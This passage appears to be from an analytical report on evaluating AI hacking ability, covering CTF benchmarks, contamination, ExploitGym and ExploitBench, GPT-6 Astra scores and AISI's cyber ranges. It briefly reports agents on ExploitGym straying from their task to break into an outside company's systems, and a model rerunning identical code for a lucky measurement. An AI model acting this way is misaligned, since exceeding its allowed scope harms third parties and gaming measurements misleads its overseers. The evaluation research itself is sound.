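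No quick check could replace reading the whole log. A search for suspicious commands picked out 28% of the flags that came from attacks and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. This is because the same command can be honest analysis in one challenge and a way of stumbling on the answer in another.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their solutions. Players publish write-ups of CTF tasks soon after a contest ends, so almost any older task could be contaminated.

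Contamination may affect scores more than the log study suggests, where only 17 of the 1,056 flags involved recall or lookup. *CTFusion*, a paper cited by Milner and colleagues, reports that agents solved 14.4% of an older public collection but only 6.3% of challenges in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, so this gap isn't an exact measure of contamination. Allowing an agent to search the web raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

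The two findings are easier to reconcile if contamination mostly works without the model remembering the flag itself. A model that has read the write-up for a task, or for a close relative of it, may recognise the trick and then carry out the attack properly, so the log would show a genuine exploit. The 17 cases are therefore a minimum. The undetected contamination matters less for judging whether a model would be useful to a real attacker, since human experts also work largely from techniques they have read about. But a task whose solution the model may have read is weak evidence of how it would cope with an unfamiliar flaw.

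Kassianik and colleagues checked for contamination in a public set of defensive exercises by withholding the company logs that a model is supposed to search to reconstruct an attack. Some models could still answer a substantial share of the questions.

### Money, attempts and refusals

Evaluators who run the same tasks on the same models can get very different scores if their elicitation differs. Kassianik and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the spending limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of Cybench with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. The lower figure comes from cutting off the same runs early.

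GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 76.2% in the same tests. Milner and colleagues also ran both models on Cybench, with a higher limit of $3, but the median across their six models was only 36% of the flags. Weaker models pull the median down, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the software around the models, or targets the agents couldn't reach, also mattered.

Refusals can distort a score even more. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and stronger model than GPT-5.5, scored 9.4% because it refused about nine attempts in ten. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all of them and scored zero. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which is reasonable if the score is for a customer who wants the work done, but the two scores are meaningless as a measure of what the models could do with safeguards off.

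Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets, so results that count attempts differently are not directly comparable. Anthropic's Cybench result is an average over single attempts, whereas Epoch AI notes that OpenAI, on its older CTF set, gave credit if the model succeeded within 12 attempts. A defender judging the danger from a patient attacker may want the score that allows multiple attempts, while a defender who would catch the attacker after one failure needs the single-attempt score.

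### ExploitGym

OpenAI has retired its internal CTF tasks because they became saturated. Its replacements include ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which give an agent known vulnerabilities in real software and measure whether it can turn them into working exploits. They don't measure whether the agent can find those vulnerabilities itself.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. The agent still proves success by retrieving a flag, which it should be able to read only by running such code.

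ExploitGym adds a check that most CTF tests lack. After an agent submits the flag, an AI judge reads the log and decides whether the agent used the assigned vulnerability. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 through the assigned vulnerability. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 210 and 120. When agents captured a flag another way, they had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Occasionally they gave up on the assigned flaw and looked for a new one.

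Wang and colleagues treat these detours as evidence of skill, which seems right, though an agent may also have known about old flaws from its training. Agents working on ExploitGym later strayed much further from their assigned task and broke into an outside company's systems, an incident covered in a later section.

Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 17% of the tasks, but some test conditions lowered the score and others raised it. The agents had one attempt and two hours per task. With six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding more exploits and showed no sign of levelling off, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after half an hour. The testers had also switched off several standard defences that make exploits harder to write. When they switched these back on and re-ran the tasks that agents had solved, successes fell by more than two-thirds, from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview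 and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers a narrower set of targets and measures performance on them more finely. Its 41 vulnerabilities are all in V8, with its normal defences on, and the agent is given the patch that fixed each flaw. The score covers 16 achievements in five successive tiers: reaching the faulty code, making the program misbehave, gaining some control inside V8's protective sandbox, extending that control beyond the sandbox, and running code of the agent's choosing. An ordinary program grades each attempt using random values that change at every check, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success or reusing an answer that worked once.

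The tiers show that models have the most trouble turning a crash into control. In May 2026 all nine models could reach the faulty code on nearly every task, and the better ones could often cause a crash. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities. None of the eight public models did so in the main test, although GPT-5.5 managed it once with OpenAI's own agent software.

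Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt. With three attempts at each task, the full set cost roughly $25,000, or about $1,400 for each vulnerability the model exploited. Google offers outside researchers $10,000 for the first working exploit of any of these flaws in the version of V8 then in use. The two prices aren't quite comparable, since Google pays only whoever is first, but they suggest that the model was already cheap compared with specialists.

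ExploitBench also supplies some of the best public evidence of better-than-expert skill. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which Mythos Preview got much further with a flaw than experienced exploit developers had thought an agent could. In one, the model carried out an approach that Lee and the person who wrote the original exploit had privately discussed and rejected as too complicated to do reliably. The model may fairly be called superhuman on that task. But the experts had rejected the approach without trying it for as long as the model did, and a few anecdotes can't show how often the model would beat them.

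A long list of tasks may test fewer skills than it seems to. Anthropic ran a similar evaluation on the Firefox browser, with five trials from each of 50 kinds of crash. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models, but Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. Picking out the most useful flaws is a real skill, but these 250 trials provide much less evidence about exploit-writing in general than trials on 250 unrelated flaws would.

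An attack requires more than complete success on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley point out that they don't grade whether an exploit would still work on a slightly different version of the software, or whether an attacker could hide it from security tools and keep access afterwards. Tests on whole networks are needed to measure whether agents can put such steps together.

### Three scores for GPT-6 Astra

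Public models failed almost completely on ExploitBench in May 2026, but by September the test was saturated. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the new model's scores as 100% on ExploitBench, 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent vulnerabilities, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the tests with safeguards off.

| | ExploitBench | Rebuilt version | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
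| Vulnerabilities | 41 in V8 | 20 in V8, June–August 2026 | 869 in applications, V8 and Linux |
| How an agent earns credit | Partial credit by stage, pooled over five attempts | Apparently only for running its own code | Only for running its own code through the assigned flaw |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits) | 30.3% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, warns that contamination may have inflated the 100% result. For example, on one task Astra failed to build an exploit from the vulnerability it had been assigned, then recalled a different published vulnerability in V8 and used it to run its own code. ExploitBench's final check confirms that the agent can run its own code, regardless of which flaw it used, but ExploitGym's judge would have rejected the result.

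OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, because of such concerns, the company assembled 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public after the end of Astra's training data, so the data couldn't have included descriptions of them. The figures of 100 and 39 measure different things, so the difference between them is not a measure of contamination.

The original score gives full credit for a task if any of five attempts reaches the top. The 39.0% appears to be an average rate of complete success. Suppose a model has a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. If the model instead solves 39% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, its success rate over five attempts is still 39%. So a change in the counting rule could account for most of the gap or none of it, depending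 on how evenly the successes are spread across tasks.

The rebuilt test is also harder in other ways. It includes official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI says some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow an agent to run its own code. Contamination probably explains part of the drop, but nobody can work out how much from these numbers.

On the original ExploitBench, Astra's score is about 1.3 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test was saturated, which hid most of the difference between the two models. On the rebuilt version, Astra's score is about 3.4 times as high, even using the more generous 11.5% for Sol instead of its official 5.5%, which was lowered by a limit on the number of turns.

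ExploitGym's 42.4% should be adjusted upward, because some of the tasks may be impossible. Many vulnerabilities can crash a program but give an attacker nothing more, and Wang and colleagues included flaws without knowing whether each was exploitable. They later estimated that 60–70% of the tasks were possible with the standard defences off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* (2026), a post by a contributor to Epoch AI's analysis who asked them. Epoch AI uses the midpoint, 65%, as the highest achievable score.

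If 65% of the 869 tasks are solvable, that is about 565 tasks. Astra solved 42.4% of all the tasks, or about 368, which is coincidentally also 65% of the solvable ones. If 60% of the tasks were solvable, Astra would have solved 71% of those, and if 70% were solvable, it would have solved 61%.

This makes 42.4% look much more impressive, and it leaves future models less room to improve than the raw score suggests. But the ceiling is an informed guess, because nobody has working exploits for all the tasks and it is very hard to prove that a flaw can't be exploited. An agent might one day exploit a flaw that is now assumed to be unexploitable. The ceiling would also be lower with defences on, so the corrected figure applies only to the easier setting.

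### A perfect score and a fresh test

A perfect score shows that a model can do the tasks in the test, at least once within the attempts and budget it had. Astra's result is strong evidence that AI can write exploits for V8, even if it sometimes used a flaw it remembered. Astra reached 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the tasks were probably well within its abilities.

A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could solve, and the next model can't improve on it. Once every leading model passes, another pass hardly changes anyone's estimate of the danger, as with the easy test in the earlier invented example.

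OpenAI also used SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how compiled programs behave. Its 262 tasks come from 19 programs that its makers developed privately, so there were no public solutions to learn from. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. These scores are good evidence of skill at reverse engineering rather than recall, though the test has almost no room left to measure further improvement.

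Sandbox Bench, another OpenAI test, is fresh and far from saturated. It has 22 CTF-style challenges in software resembling parts of the company's internal systems, and all but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. With only 22 challenges, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is too large to be luck and is unlikely to come from memorized write-ups.

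Failures on such a test are also useful because they show which kinds of target are still hard to break. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, the programs that execute other programs' code, but only five of the 14 parsers, which read files. When a score is below 100%, evaluators can also ask whether more time or money would have raised it. The advantage doesn't last long, because maintainers fix the flaws and publish the details, later models train on those details, and evaluators then need new flaws for the test.

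## Whether hacking skill comes from specialised training or general ability

GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the fresh challenges in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. OpenAI could have achieved this by giving the newer model more practice at hacking or by improving its general programming and reasoning. The score alone doesn't show which, and the two explanations have different implications.

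If developers can train hacking in isolation, the indicator claim is much weaker, and a worried developer could leave that training out. If hacking skill comes with general progress, models probably improve at several steps of an attack together. The skill is then also hard to withhold, because training a model to program well also makes it good at hacking, even if the company doesn't want that.

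Hacking skill can come from either specialised training or general ability. Training on a few hundred examples can raise a small model's hacking scores a lot. The leading models seem to have acquired most of their skill through general progress, though nobody outside the companies that built them can check how much hacking training they received.

### Teaching small models to hack

The published experiments use small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so an 8B model has 8 billion parameters.

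One way to train an agent is to have it imitate records of successful attempts. Such records are scarce for CTF tasks, because most contests take their targets offline afterwards. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) got round this by having language models simulate attempts, using 6,188 public write-ups as a guide to how the targets would have behaved. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 9,464 of the simulated attempts. On 323 tasks from three CTF collections, the 32B model's success rate rose from 22.0% to 33.4%.

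The same team also tried real targets in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They set up 658 working challenges and trained the Qwen3 models on 486 successful attempts. The 32B model reached 31.9%, so training on a few hundred real successes worked nearly as well as training on thousands of simulated ones.

These gains are large for the effort, but they start from a low base. In *Cyber-Zero* the 32B model solved 37 more tasks than before, 15 of them from a high-school-level collection and 17 from a university-level one. On Cybench, which Mythos Preview later saturated, it went from solving two of the 40 tasks to solving seven.

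In both experiments, larger general models produced the training records, chiefly DeepSeek-V3, which scored 30.3% on the same three collections. Training brought the 32B model roughly to the level of its teacher, or slightly past it, which looks more like passing on skill from a large general model than creating it from nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, beat both specialised models with 37.2%. All of the tests were CTF tasks, so the results show transfer to unfamiliar puzzles but not to anything outside hacking.

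In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the training rewards the ones that succeed. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) reports training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B this way on easy cryptography puzzles that a program can generate without limit. Afterwards the model solved 88% of its test puzzles in at least one of eight attempts. The paper gives two starting scores, 35% and 10%. The 10% is the model's result before this training on a test of mixed difficulty, but the paper describes the 88% as a result on easy puzzles, so 35% may be the fairer comparison.

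Little of this carried over to other tasks. On picoCTF, a set of 120 varied puzzles for beginners, the same model improved by one percentage point, to 8%. Two variants that had received hints during training reached 18%, up from either 7% or 10% (the paper again gives both figures). But 95 of the 120 puzzles came with files that the agent couldn't handle efficiently, which left little room for any variant to improve.

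Muzsai and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice cryptography quiz. One variant's score rose from 4% to 19%, again counting success in any of eight attempts, and the others barely changed. Even 19% is oddly low, because the questions have four to eight options, and if only one is correct, eight random guesses would include the correct answer at least 66% of the time. The models must have failed to give a usable answer to most questions, so the improvement may have more to do with answering in the right form than with cryptography.

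The networking company Cisco mixed specialised and general training, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*. Cisco began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that it had already trained on a large body of security text. It then trained the model on about two million worked examples, more than a quarter of them on security and about a third on mathematics and programming, and finished with reinforcement learning.

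The resulting model beat Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on eight of ten security tests. For example, given a description of a vulnerability, it named the right type of weakness 75% of the time, against 53% for Meta's version and 73% for the far more capable GPT-5. Most of its general scores stayed close to those of Meta's version. It was level in school mathematics, 2.4 points lower in programming and 4.6 points lower in competition mathematics. A model can evidently gain specialised knowledge with little change to its other abilities. Greater size can substitute for some specialised training, since a general Llama model about nine times as large did equally well on a quiz about cyber threats. None of these tests required the model to break into anything, so they are evidence only about security knowledge and analysis.

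| Experiment | Base model | Training | Gain | What transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3, 8B to 32B | Imitating 9,464 simulated CTF attempts | 22.0% to 33.4% (32B) | Skill on unfamiliar CTF tasks |
| *CTF-Dojo* | Qwen3, 8B to 32B | Imitating 486 real successes | 22.0% to 31.9% (32B) | Skill on unfamiliar CTF tasks |
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning on easy cryptography puzzles | 35% or 10% to 88% | 1 to 11 points on mixed CTF tasks |
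| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Security text, mixed worked examples, reinforcement learning | Ahead of Meta's chat version on 8 of 10 security tests | General scores mostly near Meta's |

### When software training made hacking worse

If hacking skill comes from general progress in programming, then training a model to program should make it a better hacker. *Cyber-Zero* contains the published evidence that is hardest to reconcile with this prediction. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, two models that other researchers had trained for software-engineering work such as fixing reported bugs. The 7B version solved no CTF tasks. The 32B version solved 12.7%, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. The team concluded that skill at debugging and code completion does not transfer to cybersecurity.

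That conclusion is too strong. The team reports that the 7B model failed because it no longer followed instructions properly, so the test did not measure whether it could hack. The two software models also nearly caught up after training on the simulated CTF attempts, scoring 16.7% and 26.3%, compared with 16.8% and 27.9% for the ordinary models after the same training. A modest amount of practice was enough to repair whatever the software training had damaged, most likely the ability to work in an unfamiliar setting with unfamiliar tools.

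It is also unclear which ordinary models SWE-agent-LM is being compared with. *Cyber-Zero* labels them Qwen2.5-Instruct, but *CTF-Dojo* reports exactly the same scores under the name Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, the programming model that SWE-agent-LM was made from. If *CTF-Dojo* is right, the figures show the same model before and after software training. Otherwise the models differ in other ways too, and it is harder to attribute the difference in scores to that training.

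The finding still matters because it shows that improving at one kind of programming need not make a model better at hacking. A small model can get much better at one task and worse at related ones.

### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

The best-known evidence for general ability comes from Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security-related tasks, and the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives much the same account and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported similar results with his company's coding model.

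Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, gives only indirect support for the view that hacking skill comes from general ability. It describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, which neither mentions security material nor rules it out. It also reports that the model went well beyond its predecessors in software engineering, reasoning, computer use, office work and research assistance as well as in hacking. One would expect improvement in so many areas at once if the gains shared a cause.

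A model can also learn much about security without any training on security tasks. The write-ups that *Cyber-Zero* relied on are public, as are many vulnerability reports and tutorials, and a model trained on the public web will learn from much of this material unless its developer filters it out. Mythos Preview could therefore have been trained on thousands of accounts of successful attacks before it was trained to carry out tasks. Training in coding and autonomous work would then have taught it to apply this knowledge by running the program, looking at the error, changing the plan and trying again.

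On this reading, the conflict with *Cyber-Zero* comes mostly from differences in model size and breadth of training. Larger models did better in that study even before any CTF training, with Qwen3 scoring 13.3% at 8B, 20.1% at 14B and 22.0% at 32B. Larger models also seem to withstand narrow training better, since the small software model lost its whole score and the larger one lost a little under half. Mythos Preview is presumably much larger than either.

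SWE-agent-LM was trained on essentially one kind of work, while Mythos Preview was trained on many. Breadth of training mattered even within hacking. When Zhuo and colleagues used only a tenth of their training challenges, the 14B model scored 58.2% on the easiest collection, slightly below the 60.4% it scored with no training. With all the challenges, it scored 73.6%. The smaller set also contained fewer examples, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

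Undisclosed training data could also explain the conflict, and outsiders cannot rule it out. Anthropic could have labelled security-relevant exercises as "coding" in good faith, because the two fields overlap. Many bugs are vulnerabilities, and a model that learns to repair memory errors also learns what they look like. A developer could settle the question only by training two large models that were identical except that one never saw a security exercise, which would be very expensive.

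Anthropic's account is probably broadly right, because size and breadth are enough to explain the conflict and they fit the published figures. It is unknown how much hacking practice, if any, was mixed in with the coding.

Anthropic's response shows how awkward it is to withhold hacking skill when it comes with a model's other abilities. The company decided against general release largely because of the model's hacking ability. It offered access only to partner organisations for defensive security work, so customers who wanted a better model for programming or research could not use it.

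### Hacking trends and general trends

If general progress drives hacking skill, the two should speed up and slow down together. The evidence is thin, but it points that way.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend is a straight line fitted to models released since early 2025. GPT-5.5 had a smaller lead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI still judges Mythos Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

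Anthropic used a similar method to measure general ability. The method fits a statistical model that places tests and AI systems on one scale. Success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one, and a system can get a score without taking every test. Using results from roughly 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, Anthropic found that its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on when the faster improvement is taken to begin.

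One figure is a lead in months and the other is a ratio of speeds, but they can be compared. A developer that progresses at 1.86 times its old rate gains 0.86 months on the old trend every month, so it is seven months ahead after about eight months. At 4.3 times the old rate, it takes about two months. A general speed-up of the size Anthropic measured could therefore produce a seven-month lead in hacking without any special effort on hacking.

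This check is rough because the two indexes use different benchmarks, and Epoch AI's trend covers several companies while Anthropic's covers one. Few of Anthropic's tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so the model's general score has wide error bars. A jump in both indexes also doesn't rule out extra hacking practice, since a company could improve its general training and add security exercises in the same year. Anthropic attributes the general speed-up to advances by its human researchers, but has not published the details.

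Epoch AI's results are also uneven within hacking. Much of the jump came from tests of writing exploits and attacking simulated networks. The evidence of a leap in finding vulnerabilities was much less clear, because earlier models were already very good at it and no benchmark for it was hard enough to show further improvement. This unevenness is compatible with general progress. Writing an exploit takes many dependent steps, so a model that has become better at sustained work of any kind should improve more at that than at spotting a suspicious line of code.

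Time horizons might allow a more direct comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the same task. Researchers can calculate one time horizon for hacking and another for ordinary software work and compare how fast each grows, though the result would depend on the choice of tasks. Lyptus Research has worked on time horizons for hacking, and Epoch AI's index includes some of Lyptus's test runs.

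General ability also improves unevenly. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The weaknesses they reported included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. In one case, after finishing a task to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. A high hacking score can therefore reflect broad technical ability without indicating good judgement.

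### Refusals and tools

A model may become more useful to hackers without becoming more skilled. Some companies offer special versions of their models for security work, and Epoch AI's data include a result for one called GPT-5.5-cyber. A developer could make such a version by training a model further on security, which adds skill, or by removing its refusals, which lets users access skill the model already had. It isn't clear from the name which method was used. A fair test would compare the special version with the ordinary model with its safeguards off. If the two scored the same, only the refusals had changed.

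A test score can also understate a model's hacking ability. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scores far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has filters that detect hacking work and pass it to Opus 4.8, so its score is in effect Opus 4.8's and could be far below what Fable 5 itself can do.

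Filtering of this kind lets a company sell a general model while blocking its use for hacking, which is less drastic than withholding the whole model from the public. Anthropic's evidence suggested that its filters were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Filtering works only while the company runs the model on its own computers, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters out.

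Some specialised skill is in the software that directs the model, not in the model itself. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems, some of them from Alias Robotics, a security company where many of the authors work. PentestGPT, from 2023, kept a running plan of the attack outside the language model because the model tended to lose track of the attack. It improved on the results of GPT-3.5 alone by 228.6%. A later system gave the model calculations of how an attacker and a defender would respond to each other, and its success rate in 44 simulated tests rose from 20.0% to 42.9%.

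Alias Robotics also makes security-specialised language models, and it reports that they have improved rapidly on Cybench. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement comes from the specialised training, because specialised models usually inherit much of their ability from a general model, as the Qwen3 and Llama experiments show. Their scores can rise from one version to the next because the general models have improved.

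### Mayhem and other truly narrow hackers

Mayhem was the narrow system that won DARPA's 2016 contest between machines. ForAllSecure, a company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, built it to find flaws in compiled programs. Mayhem rapidly tried huge numbers of inputs and also used mathematical analysis to work out which inputs would reach which parts of the code. The contest ran on a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had created for it, so Mayhem faced little of the complexity of ordinary software.

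That same week Mayhem played against people in the CTF contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. It finished last of 15 teams, but the other 14 were among the best in the world, and it was impressive for Mayhem to compete at all. The organisers had adopted DARPA's simplified system, which Mayhem had already used. Mayhem could not have attacked a website, solved a cipher or read an email, and even winning the contest would not have suggested that it could.

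More recent narrow systems have proved fragile. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) simulated a company network of 11 machines in which an agent had to find data and get it out. They trained several kinds of agent by trial and error on five versions of the network, then tested them on a sixth that differed only in its addresses.

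A standard type of learning agent won 25% to 35% of its games when trained and tested on the same network, but only 2% to 3% when tested on the renumbered one. An agent that chose its moves at random won 6%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general language model with no training on the game, won 95%.

The best of the narrow agents won 66% of the time. Its designers had it identify machines by their role instead of their address, and it needed 331,000 practice games. Ondřej and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which gpt-oss-120b analysed the situation and small specialised models chose the move. The hybrid won 52% of the time, so gpt-oss-120b did much worse when specialists made the decision.

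The comparison somewhat favours the language model. Its prompt contained the rules and examples of valid actions, it used far more computing power per move, and its training data presumably included text about networks. The simulation also reduces hacking to five types of action. But a general system is general because of such broad training, and real attackers constantly meet networks they have never seen.

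### Whether today's leading hackers are narrow

The systems that score highest on hacking tests, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, are general language models. Their training may well have included a lot of hacking practice, and their skill is uneven, but neither fact makes them similar to Mayhem. The idea of a system that excels at hacking and can do nothing else fits the systems of 2016 much better than those of 2026.

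The indicator claim therefore has some force for these models. A developer that reports a big jump in hacking has probably made a model better at most technical work with a checkable result. The inference is much weaker for an unfamiliar small model, which might have got its score from training on 486 examples. To draw the inference, an evaluator needs to know how the model was trained, or at least test it on something other than hacking.

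The same experiments also show that leaving hacking out of a model's training would be a limited safeguard. Even if the skill were easy to separate from the model's other abilities, anyone with the weights could train some of it back in. So far, published attempts have brought small models only to about the level of the general models they learned from, so the hacking ability of the best open general models is a rough guide to how far such retraining can go.

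## Whole attacks on simulated networks

The misuse claim requires a model to carry out whole attacks as well as solve single puzzles. Evaluators test whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Until April 2026, no AI had finished AISI's main range, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network in every run they completed. But neither network had a security team watching it, and agents have done worse in tests with decoys and active defences.

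### How a range works

A range usually consists of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as programs on a bigger one. Its builders add accounts, files and services like those of a real company, and connect the machines so that an intruder can reach some only through others. The agent starts on one machine with hacking tools and an objective, such as stealing a particular database. A program records how far the agent gets, and the evaluators then reset the network for the next run.

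The invented puzzle about the village library ended as soon as the player saw the librarian's page. On a range, reaching that page might be the first of thirty steps. The player might find a password in the librarian's notes, discover that it also opens a computer at the town hall, and then have to work out which of twenty servers there holds the payroll.

An agent on a range therefore has to plan which machines to focus on, carry what it learns at one step into the next, and recover when something fails. This can be hard for a language model because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and after many hours the log of its work exceeds that limit. On AISI's main range, the software around the model condenses the older parts of the log, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). If condensing removes an important password or the record of which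 routes the agent has already tried, the agent may keep repeating the same steps.

Ranges also let evaluators give partial credit, which most CTF tasks don't. Evaluators can count completed steps to see models improving long before any of them finishes a whole attack.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to steal protected data from a company's internal database, which requires scouting the network, stealing login details, moving between machines and working out what a compiled program does. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The network has weak defences, and its builders made sure there was at least one route through it.

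Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had done so in 3 of 10 attempts and had completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures imply that its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, a little over half the attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost matched this within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives its result as 2 runs out of 10, and The Decoder reported that it also averaged about 22 steps. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better again. The table includes these later results, from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

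| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | None reported |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that score this close together. Even the rise from three successes to six could be chance. If luck alone had decided which nine of those 20 runs succeeded, the newer version would have had six or more of the successes about 18% of the time. The case for a real improvement is stronger because the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

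Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery, so it is closer to the attacks that might cause mass harm. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded three times, which shows that a model can get through both the office and industrial parts of the simulation, though a real plant would also have operators and manual controls.

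A model that is slightly more reliable at each step of an attack can finish the whole attack far more often, because small failure rates compound. If an attack has 32 equally hard and independent steps, a model that gets each step right 96.3% of the time finishes 30% of its runs, and one that gets each step right 98.4% of the time finishes 60%. In practice, a few hard steps probably stop most runs.

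Models also perform better with more computing. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and results were still improving at that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect to do better.

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks on its own once given access. Other models soon caught up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability and export controls, says that by August 2026 such attacks on weakly defended networks were no longer confined to a few closed models.

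### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges were harder. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find a way through a network where nobody had intentionally planted one. Zero Energy lacked The Last Ones' guarantee that a persistent agent would be near a solution somewhere.

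The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on the machines that looks for malicious programs. The models started on a Linux machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section.

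AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-6.2 Astra was unreleased when AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded on the range with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

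The result surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The title refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted this with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building it. The results compare models with one another, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than a good human team, though at $168 for a typical run it is certainly cheaper.

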